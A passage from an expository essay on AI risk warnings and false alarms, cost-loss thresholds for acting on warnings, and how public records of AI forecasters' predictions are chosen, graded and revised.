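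Even then, they would have done better by following the advice every time. At the 20% threshold, their average expected cost per night was $1,050 with advice alone and $991 with the probability as well. Following the advice would have cost $920, and salting every night would have cost $1,000.

In an earlier experiment with the same task, LeClerc gave some students poor forecasts first and better ones later. Their trust didn't recover when the forecasts improved. This is the best evidence here that distrust lasts, though the students did the whole task in one sitting.

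### From tornadoes to AI

These studies make it plausible that frequent, costly and unexplained false alarms reduce the response to later warnings. Applying their numbers to AI would be a mistake. People in tornado-prone areas hear many warnings and usually learn within an hour whether each one was right. A warning about AI in the next decade takes a decade to check, and nobody will hear enough such warnings to learn how often they come true.

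The cost of responding also differs. The students in LeClerc's study paid for salt each time they followed a false alarm. Most people who hear a warning about AI pay nothing, so they have less to resent if it proves wrong. Governments and companies would pay for precautions, so their leaders might become hard to persuade even while polls show that the public is worried. A government that had restricted AI for years and seen no disaster would be in much the same position as the students.

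Tornado warnings also come from a single official source. People who warn about AI disagree, with estimates of the risk ranging from negligible to almost certain. One commenter compared this to a village with many boys, each giving a different chance that the wolf will come. Villagers could stop listening to the most alarmed boy and still trust the others, or stop listening to all of them. We can't tell from the weather research which is more likely.

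Pandemics may be the closest comparison, because they are rare and global. SARS did not become the pandemic that people feared in 2003, and the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was milder than many had feared. Some people blame these apparent false alarms for the slow response to COVID-19. But Taiwan, which suffered badly from SARS, reacted to COVID-19 faster than most countries. People may become more careful after a near miss if they remember it as a real danger.

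### When a warning is worth its cost

A high rate of false alarms can be a sign that a warning system is working well. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, show this with the fable. Let C be the cost of responding and L the loss that a response would prevent. If the chance of a wolf is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Responding is therefore worthwhile when:

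> p > C / L

In one estimate based on the fable of the boy who cried wolf, six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60 by responding, while a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. Since $60 is 10% of $600, the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. If he shouted only when the chance was exactly 10%, nine out of ten shouts would be false alarms and the villagers would still be right to respond. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding when about two-thirds of the shouts had been false.

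L has to be the avoidable loss. If the villagers usually arrived too late and saved only a tenth of the sheep's value, they would be spending $60 to save $60, so they would break even only if they were certain of a wolf. This matters for AI because extinction is such a large loss that, if L were the whole loss, the rule would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. A precaution that doesn't reduce the risk has no benefit to justify it, and one that increases some other risk could do harm. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster can therefore disagree about whether to act.

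A run of quiet years is only weak evidence against warnings that gave low probabilities. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers stop listening after two such warnings come to nothing, and the wolf eats them on the third day. If someone gives five independent warnings of 5% and is exactly right about the odds, all five will pass without harm 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Five quiet warnings therefore favour a sceptic who said there was no danger by only 1.3 to 1. The chance of an unbroken quiet run falls below 5% only after 59 such warnings. If the boy had instead correctly put the risk at 50% each time, five quiet days would have only a 3% chance, so after such a run the villagers should doubt his odds.

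### When silence is better

The rule assumes that everyone responds. If only a share q of people respond, the expected cost after a warning is q × C for those who act plus (1 − q) × p × L for those who don't. The saving compared with silence is:

> q × (p × L − C)

This is positive whenever p is above C / L, however small q is. A poor response makes a warning less useful, but does not on its own make it worse than silence. Silence can be better only if a false alarm today reduces the response to a more important warning later.

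Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 2%. A forecaster puts that chance at 5% and expects a warning to bring 80% of the benefit of a full response. The warning is worth $1.2 million on average, after costs. The forecaster also knows that another warning will be needed later, with the same costs. The table shows how much a false alarm now would have to reduce the response to the later warning before staying silent now became the better choice.

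| Probability in the later warning | Fall in response that makes silence better now |
|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible (84 points, more than the 80 there are to lose) |
| 20% | 14 percentage points |
| 50% | 5 percentage points |
| 90% | 3 percentage points |

Staying silent to save credibility therefore makes sense if a much clearer warning is coming and people lose trust easily. If the clearer warning has only a one-in-ten chance of coming, the fall in response would have to be ten times as large to justify silence, or more than 50 points in the third row. But small losses of trust can add up over many warnings. If today's false alarm reduced the response to ten later 5% warnings, a fall of about 8 points would be enough to justify silence. Nobody has measured how much a false alarm about AI reduces the response to later warnings.

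People who worry about AI disagree over how loudly to warn, partly because they disagree about how the danger will arrive. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually, with obvious accidents along the way, has a reason to save their credibility for when those accidents happen. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly has no clearer sign to wait for, so they should speak now and accept that they may look foolish.

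Roulston and Smith calculated the best probability threshold for a forecaster who gives many warnings. In one version of their model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the response rate equals the warning threshold, so people respond to half of the warnings if the threshold is 50%. When precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the forecaster should wait for a probability of about 58%, although the simple rule would be to warn at almost any probability. The UK's weather service used a threshold of about 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high if everyone responded.

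That result shouldn't encourage people to keep quiet about rare disasters. When confident forecasts are rare and people strongly dislike false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5% in the model, because there are too few such forecasts for the extra trust to do much good. Misses also damage trust, and LeClerc suspects they are why his students stopped doing better at the 40% threshold.

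### Changing the wording

Stating a probability has the best experimental support. Besides LeClerc's results, Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Some saw the probability of the loss, some a plain recommendation, some both, and some neither. Probabilities did more to persuade students to abandon their usual choice when they should. The crying-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations, because they sounded certain and then turned out wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining how they had worked out the recommendation could replace giving the probability.

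Low probabilities can make people too relaxed, however. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting became worthwhile when the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw that probability salted less than students who saw only a forecast temperature. Warnings about AI often give probabilities in this range or below it. LeClerc suggests comparing a rare danger with its normal level. Doctors do this when they say that smokers are almost six times as likely to get lung cancer, which sounds more serious than a risk of 1.25%. But AI catastrophes have no normal rate to compare with.

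Warnings that include numbers also need clear wording. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg thought Hubinger made this sound like a fun fact, and that Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project had buried their warnings in dry qualifiers. Jones mocked the "nice round number" and asked for evidence. Someone giving a warning could answer both complaints by stating the probability, the reasons for it and the recommended action together.

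Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it could well take more than a decade, but that work has to start now because the AI might come sooner and the work will take a long time. This is honest, and it gives critics no date to count down to. But an undated warning can never be proved wrong, which is a fair reason to distrust it, and Jones interpreted one as setting a deadline anyway. In early 2025, one writer on AI safety dealt with this by setting a limit, saying that if AI able to disempower humanity didn't emerge within ten years, it would be fair to conclude that the AI safety community had cried wolf. With a limit like this, listeners know when to stop believing the warning, and the writer doesn't have to pretend to know the year of the disaster.

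Overconfident warnings are a bad plan for someone who may need to give a second one, and they would require people who believe in a 10% risk to say something they think is false. One commenter defended them, arguing that it is very hard to get urgent political action if all communication is hedged, and that overconfidence would damage credibility only with technical experts. That might be right about the first warning.

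People who issue warnings could also grade them by level. A commenter on the 5% parable pointed to counter-terrorism, where officials agree in advance on alert levels and what to do at each. Another noticed that the boy could mean either that there is a 5% chance of a wolf on any evening or that he has just heard something in the bushes. The villagers should build a better fence in the first case and get out of bed in the second. Similarly, a standing risk from AI might justify research and regular testing, while a specific finding about one model might justify stopping its release.

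The cost-loss rule can be used to match actions to warning levels. If each of three precautions would prevent the same $50 million loss, one costing $500,000 is worth taking once the probability of the loss reaches 1%, one costing $5 million at 10%, and one costing $25 million at 50%. False alarms at the lowest level would be frequent, but each would cost only $500,000. LeClerc's and Bolton and Katok's results suggest publishing the probability alongside the level, so that people with different costs can decide for themselves.

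Warning levels work only if they can go down as well as up. The United States used a five-colour scale for terrorist threats from 2002 to 2011, and officials never lowered it below yellow, the middle colour. A scale for AI would need written conditions for lowering the level, agreed before anyone raised it.

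## How forecasters' public records are kept

In autumn 2026, published assessments of how accurate AI forecasts had been differed widely. Of the five famous predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September, one had come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, scored its own predictions since 2018 at 48%. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events and concluded that most people had expected too little from AI. These results are compatible because the three records cover different predictions.

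To interpret a record, a reader needs to know who chose the predictions, who graded them and what the score measures. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| Kind of record | Who chooses the predictions | Who grades them | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-graded scorecard | The forecaster | The forecaster | Flat claims that came true |
| Outside ledger | The grader | The grader | Flat claims that came true, often by criteria written afterwards |
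| Forecasting platform | Staff and users who write questions | Staff or the question's writer | Accuracy of probabilities, or trading profit |
| Standing panel | The organisers | The organisers | Accuracy on questions put to the whole panel |
| Public bet | The two bettors | The bettors or an agreed judge | Which side won |

### Brooks's yearly list

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been a little too optimistic about the pace of change.

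Many of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. They fail only if the event happens before that year, so they can't show that he expected it decades too soon. For example, he predicted no permanent human colony on Mars before 2036. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but still expects to mark them as not wrong. A prediction that also gives a latest year is more informative. He wrote that a major city would clear ordinary cars from a large area to make room for driverless ones no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He now thinks the first date will hold but the second may not.

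In the same post, he graded seven predictions before their dates arrived. One was that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. Both companies in the business had stopped flying, so an outside grader would have recorded a miss. He introduced the prediction as one that events had guaranteed was correct, then admitted a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic.

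Brooks can also be strict with himself. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, meaning taxis that need no remote human help. He now also counts services such as Waymo, whose staff can send instructions to a car that needs help, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. But in 2025 he introduced a label, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like ones he thought would take longer but aren't quite what companies had promised. Though his reasons are fair, readers should be wary when a forecaster adds a category for apparent misses seven years into a record.

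### How much is a partial worth?

The State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they count as hits. The choice matters even more for the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits and five partials and would score 20%, 45% or 70%.

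A prediction should be scored as partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. A 2023 prediction that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse during the 2024 US election campaign was scored as partial. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the reason as "Not yet, but there's still time." The prediction should have been marked as still open.

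Some predictions were also graded as hits too generously. One from 2021 said that a small model would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model offered as proof failed on both counts, scoring 89.53% against a record of 90.88% with about a fifth as many parameters. Another supposed hit was that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment. The evidence was that Anthropic, which builds and sells AI models, had raised up to $4 billion. Regrading these two as misses would lower the strict score from 48% to 45%.

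Outsiders can find such problems only because the authors publish the wording and a reason for every verdict. But the authors don't publish probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they should have expected a score above or below 48%.

Hit rates also depend on how specific the predictions are. In the Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S*, a university group graded 141 predictions by 68 authors and found 78 correct, 42 partly correct and 21 wrong. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the hit rate was 70%, well above the State of AI Report's 57%. But the predictions came without probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and the Laboratory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes many of them as almost impossible to get wrong. The group therefore also rated each prediction's specificity, which averaged 3.1 out of 5.

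### Outside ledgers

An outside grader has less reason to be lenient than forecasters grading themselves, but still has to decide what each prediction meant. The only prediction the AI Forecast Ledger counts as correct is that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said only that the chance was at least 16%. He deserves some credit for giving it a higher chance than his opponent in a bet did, but he didn't predict that it would happen. Without this hit, the ledger's record would be none out of four.

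The ledger also lists Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists as missed because the number of radiologists grew, but that growth tests only the broader reading of his claim. The ledger's criteria were written years after he made the claim.

The two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which is a useful safeguard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published that essay in June 2024 and argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026 a grader judged eight of its main predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, since the best ones were only about three to six months behind. That verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

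A reader objected that open models were much further behind the best ones than the grader thought. The grader kept the verdict of "on track" but agreed that the margin wasn't huge. Because the condition is in writing, neither can easily change the test later. An "on track" verdict is still a forecast by the grader, so it shouldn't count as a hit. The AI Forecast Ledger leaves such cases out of its total.

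### How selection makes the verdict

Suppose people make 100 predictions for the same year. Eighty are cautious, and 60% of them come true. The other 20 are bold and get all the press coverage, and 20% of them come true. A complete record would show 52% accuracy, but a record of only the publicized predictions would show 20%. The cautious predictions that came true could still have greatly underestimated progress. For example, a prediction that AI will score at least 40% on a test counts as correct if it scores 94%.

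Some collections leave out predictions that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Another version by Keenable lists 23, one per person, and all but one were too early. Boys Who Cried AI collects forecasts that have failed or are still open. These lists are useful for finding old quotations, but they can't show how often people are right.

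*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it checked for 2025 had overestimated AI, even though the review isn't limited to failures. It warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) follows three people, with 12 to 22 claims each. This reduces the bias towards famous quotations, although someone still has to choose the people and the claims.

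Few ledgers track predictions that AI will disappoint. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* is an exception. In it, Luu grades Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, and Google's and Microsoft's grew by at least 15%. Luu found Zitron wrong on nearly everything he checked. But outside graders also make mistakes. Luu writes that Ray Kurzweil scored 7% on the same predictions for which Kurzweil claimed 86%, when the 7% came from a different list.

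No record includes the predictions that people decided not to publish. In 2018, Brooks almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. That was sensible, and it also kept what would so far have been a bad miss off his record. For predictions that people did publish, a random sample would remove most of the bias. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked readers what they wanted from an automated grading project, and one reader requested a database of exact wordings, or at least a large random sample.

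### Platforms

Forecasters on Metaculus can choose which questions to answer, but they don't write the criteria for judging their own past claims or grade themselves. The site keeps their probabilities and scores them against those of other people who answered the same question. Manifold records trading profits, which depend on the size and timing of a person's bets as well as their accuracy. The writer of a Manifold question often decides the answer, though staff take over some questions.

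Even with good scoring, the result depends on who is included. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. They beat a team of all 274 bots by about 12 points. Someone could use the same tournament to argue that AI has caught up with professionals or that it is far behind.

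Alexander also complains that platforms have only a small sample of general-interest questions and are "constantly trying to screw you ...". On markets, long questions tie up traders' money for years when they could be using it on questions that settle sooner.

### Bets

Long Bets, a website that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, specialises in claims that take years to settle. Both sides put up stakes and publish their arguments, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. In the site's first bet, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor each staked $10,000 on opposite sides of Kurzweil's Turing test prediction. They agreed detailed rules for the judges and interviews in advance. But an even-money bet gives little information about how confident each side is, because someone who is 51% sure will take the same side as someone who is 99% sure.

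Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by publishing probabilities. They had been arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and looked for an event whose probability they disagreed about. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win gold, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 (16% against 8%). If none did, it would favour Christiano by only 1.1 to 1 (92% against 84%).

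In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's Brier score (0.71) was better than Christiano's (0.85), but both were far worse than a flat 50% forecast would have scored. The result was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the 2025 systems failed to solve it.

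The terms were less clear than the numbers. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano later wrote that he would have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Before the contest, he set out detailed terms in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, and a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. The market would resolve as "yes" if either man acknowledged success, so they could decide the outcome of other people's trades.

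### LEAP's panel and a misread question

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid many of these selection problems. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers plan to run monthly surveys until 2028. They choose the questions and put each one to a whole group. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

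The Forecasting Research Institute misreported 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress. The figure came from a question three and a half pages long. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the key sentence, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of 2030.

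An example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far such a percentage can be from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The average expected share is then 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%, not the 23% they believe. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

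A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake, and titotal raised it with the Institute. The corrected report gives the 23% as a share of panelists. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell how many of the answers are really probabilities.

The Institute had a good reason for asking about votes. It can count them in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points, but suggested first asking the experts directly how likely rapid progress is, then adding questions about the panel's vote. The direct answers would be hard to score, but readers would know what the experts believed.

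### Edits, missing pages and early exits

The owner of a forecasting record can improve it without forecasting any better, by changing or removing old entries. The AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts on August 15, 2026 and 11 on September 4. Its score stayed at one out of five, so the missing forecast hadn't been settled, but the totals don't show why it disappeared. The ledger keeps better records of individual claims. The radiologist entry has a dated history showing that the site withdrew its first verdict after a day and graded the claim again a week later. The entry also links to archived copies of its sources.

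The State of AI Report promises never to edit a prediction's original wording. But its 2024 edition broadened one prediction to say that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models. The report counts that prediction as a hit, though a note beside the verdict acknowledges the change. Manifold also changed the title of its Olympiad market from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", but it logged the change and its date.

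The site World Monitor scores only a rolling window of its recent geopolitical forecasts, so old misses eventually drop out. It withdrew its scorecard's figures in October 2026 after an audit found scoring errors. Brooks deleted his older yearly comments because the table had become too long, but told readers which earlier scorecard still has them. The AI 2027 team also dropped old predictions from a later grading, though its first grading remains public.

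Forecasters can also stop before a bad result. Suppose 1,000 people publish one prediction a year, each with an even chance of coming true, and delete their pages after their first miss. After five years, about 31 will remain, all with perfect records and no skill. A promise like Brooks's prevents this if the forecaster keeps it. Skipping hard questions can have a similar effect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes every question optional, which probably attracts more people but makes their scores harder to compare.

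### AI models as graders

AI can check far more predictions than a person has time for, and some graders already use it. The AI Forecast Ledger has two models, DeepSeek and Grok, check its verdicts. Both graded Hinton's prediction a miss and the Olympiad prediction a hit. But when they apply criteria the site wrote, their agreement doesn't show that those criteria match what Hinton said or how confident Yudkowsky was. The models may also make the same mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same text.

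Asking for a grade without giving criteria is worse. In Taylor-Watt's *AI predictions 2025 report card*, three AI assistants graded a set of predictions. ChatGPT and Claude both gave 8 out of 10 to the prediction that Google would lead in AI video and world-building, but the prompt didn't define an 8.

Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes how a forecaster reviewed ten predictions in August with help from two models, Fable and Sol. Fable's answer to one was that an AI had probably organised a child's birthday party but that nobody had documented it, while Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. The forecaster leaned towards Sol's answer and called the result unclear. Fable's first answer to another was that AI could make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt, but when the forecaster asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.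 Requiring an example that a person can check is a good rule for human graders too.

### What a fair record needs

At a minimum, the keeper of a record should publish:

- the original wording and date of each prediction, with an archived copy of the source;
- the rule for choosing predictions, fixed before anyone knows the results;
- the forecaster's probability, or a note that there wasn't one;
- the resolution criteria, who wrote them and when;
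- the grader's name, reasons and any interest in the result;
- the score with partials counted as misses, as half and as hits;
- every open, void, withdrawn and skipped prediction;
- a dated log of every change.

Metaculus comes closest to meeting the whole list, but it can't score a chief executive who never forecasts there. The State of AI Report gives wordings and reasons but no probabilities. Someone starting a small scorecard could meet every item with a spreadsheet and an hour or two of work a month.

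### What public grading may discourage

People might stop saying what they think if strangers will grade it for years. Christiano's first reaction in 2021 was that an Olympiad gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He then looked at past problems and medal cutoffs, and raised his estimate to 8% the same week. A hostile record-keeper could quote only the first remark. Forecasters who expect that will keep their early thoughts to themselves, and others will have less chance to correct them. Graders can reduce this problem by scoring only the forecast that a person calls final, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did.

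Nobody seems to have measured how much grading deters people. Forecasters already have strong reasons to be less than candid. A writer quoted by Luu points out that the surest way to build a following is to leave no room for doubt. But forecasters can change their minds in public without much fuss. A year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) says plainly in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the models are now close.

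The objection that grading favours short-run questions is harder to answer. *2025 in AI predictions* prefers near-term claims because they can be evaluated sooner. The State of AI Report gives its predictions only a year, so it marked as a miss its 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. By 2022, chips were at the centre of US export controls. The grade was correct for the date, but a reader who saw only the score wouldn't learn that the prediction had identified something important. Easily graded questions may also give a distorted picture of AI. A forecast on Planned Obsolescence uses tasks chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI.

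*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to find the panelists who were most accurate on short-run questions, such as benchmark scores, and see what they believe about larger questions. The institute's 2022 tournament gives little reason for confidence in this plan, because accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risks.

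*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes another method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments about events too distant to grade. This gives them a score now, but it rewards them for predicting the group's view even when the group is wrong. If the 2022 tournament had scored its question on the MATH benchmark this way, the best answer would have been the other superforecasters' forecast, which gave the actual result only a 9% chance.

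## What to change after a missed date

A public record can show that a date was wrong, but people still have to decide what to change. Many forecasters change nothing. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics over almost twenty years and listed the reasons they gave for discounting their misses. Some of those reasons are good, so a grader who rejects them all will make mistakes too.

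### Explaining a miss away

According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), forecasters whose predictions fail can always use two defences described by Tetlock, claiming that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

It is fair to call a missed forecast "almost right" when someone measured how close the event came. If a forecaster predicted that AI would score 85% on a test by December and it scored 84%, the miss is hardly evidence against the forecaster. Without a measurement, the forecaster has only a feeling that it was close. Forecasters should also admit when a correct forecast was almost wrong. In July 2025, AI solved just enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who predicted gold, and would have called the forecast "almost right" had AI solved one problem fewer, should accept that it nearly failed. The experts Tetlock studied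 rarely did this, and blamed bad luck for misses far more often than they credited good luck for hits.

The defence that "only the timing was off" is true of Simon's chess prediction, which came true about thirty years late. This defence is stronger when the remaining wait is shrinking. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that an event would happen in 2025, and in 2025 they predict 2027. Their expected wait has fallen from five years to two, which fits slow but real progress. If they instead predict 2030, the wait is still five years, and they should be able to name some step towards the event that has happened since 2020. Someone who thinks the event is equally likely every year can honestly keep giving the same wait, but they should have stated that assumption when they made the first prediction.

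Forecasters can defend a miss by saying that a condition was not met only if they wrote the condition down beforehand and independent evidence shows that it failed. Some forecasters instead blame an outside shock they never mentioned, such as a war that stops exports of computer chips. The miss should still count in the score, because an unconditional probability already includes the chance of war. But it may be poor evidence about how well the forecaster understands AI. A grader can check this by comparing the forecast with events up to the day the war began. If AI was already far behind schedule, the war isn't the main reason for the miss.

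Other experts told Tetlock that politics is too chaotic for anyone to predict. That may be true of AI as well, but a forecaster who believes it should have given a wide range of dates, and should give one next time. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger does less harm than underestimating it. This can justify a precaution but not a higher probability, and someone who believed 10% and said 50% to get people to act wasn't forecasting. Readers can check this defense by looking for a note, written before the date, that gives the honest probability separately from the harm from each kind of error.

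### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous study of a missed date is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group, pretending to be believers.

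No saucers came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message saying the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light. This is a nearly pure example of the defence that a warning prevented the harm. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now sought it and believed more firmly than before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. In his account, winning new believers would ease that discomfort.

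The book's account is probably wrong. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had recruited actively before the date. One leading follower, a doctor, sent out press releases and lost his university job after trying to convert student patients. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered, for example by faking psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. Even if the group had behaved as the book describes, nobody could know what it would have done without him.

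One participant in a forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, thought Kelly somewhat exaggerated the gap between the book and the facts, but said they had read neither the book nor the archives. Other research supports Kelly's general point. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger predicted, and some found that a failed date reduced recruiting or conviction.

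The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed dates. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that don't, which makes survival look more common than it is.

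This history gives little reason to expect that people who warn about AI will become more fervent after a missed date, and it doesn't show that they would be irrational to carry on. Martin's flood was predicted for one particular night, whereas a forecast with a median of 2030 gives an even chance that the event will not have happened by then.

### How much one miss should change

Tetlock's experts often changed their beliefs too little. He placed them on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who draw on many small ones. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after a surprise, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at 74%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs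 moved in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, so they saw less to correct.

In a longer review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that few experts considered unprompted how likely an event would be if their own view of the world were wrong. You need that probability to work out how much a miss should count.

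The same applies to judging a forecaster. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless. When careful forecasters give a claim a 50% chance, it comes true half the time. When careless ones do, it comes true only 15% of the time. The forecaster then misses once. A careful forecaster had a 50% chance of missing and a careless one 85%, so the chance that this one is careful falls to:

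> 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.85) = 37%

After three independent misses, the chance is 0.50³ / (0.50³ + 0.85³), or 17%. A difference in log scores measures the same evidence, but for individual forecasts instead of types of forecaster. The table also shows the result for a reader who began with more trust.

| Results | Chance of "careful", starting at 50% | Chance of "careful", starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
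| One miss | 37% | 84% |
| Three misses | 17% | 65% |
| Three misses, then a hit | 40% | 86% |
| One hit | 77% | 97% |

Two readers can therefore see the same three misses and reasonably disagree about whether to keep listening to the forecaster. A hit also outweighs two misses here, because careless forecasters rarely get a hit.

A miss affects the forecaster's reputation more than it affects the odds of the next prediction. Before any results, the reader who started at 50% should have given the forecaster's next "50%" claim a 32.5% chance of coming true. That chance falls to 28% after one miss and 21% after three. Taking the forecaster's 50% at face value was therefore a larger mistake than forgetting to adjust for a single miss.

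If all three predictions failed because the forecaster misjudged the pace of AI in one year, they should count as little more than one miss, and the answer lies between 17% and 37%. A miss also counts for more when the forecaster was more confident. If a careful forecaster's 90% claims come true 90% of the time and a careless forecaster's come true half the time, a single miss at 90% lowers the chance that the forecaster is careful from 50% to 17%, the same drop as three misses at 50%. All of this applies equally to a sceptic who keeps predicting that AI will not do things it then does.

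### Finding the assumption that failed

When a forecast came from a model, people can find what it got wrong by checking the model's assumptions one at a time, rather than by judging the forecaster. They can often start before the predicted date. A good example is the biological anchors forecast, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. It put AGI around the 2050s, so it hasn't missed yet, but the date now looks much too late.

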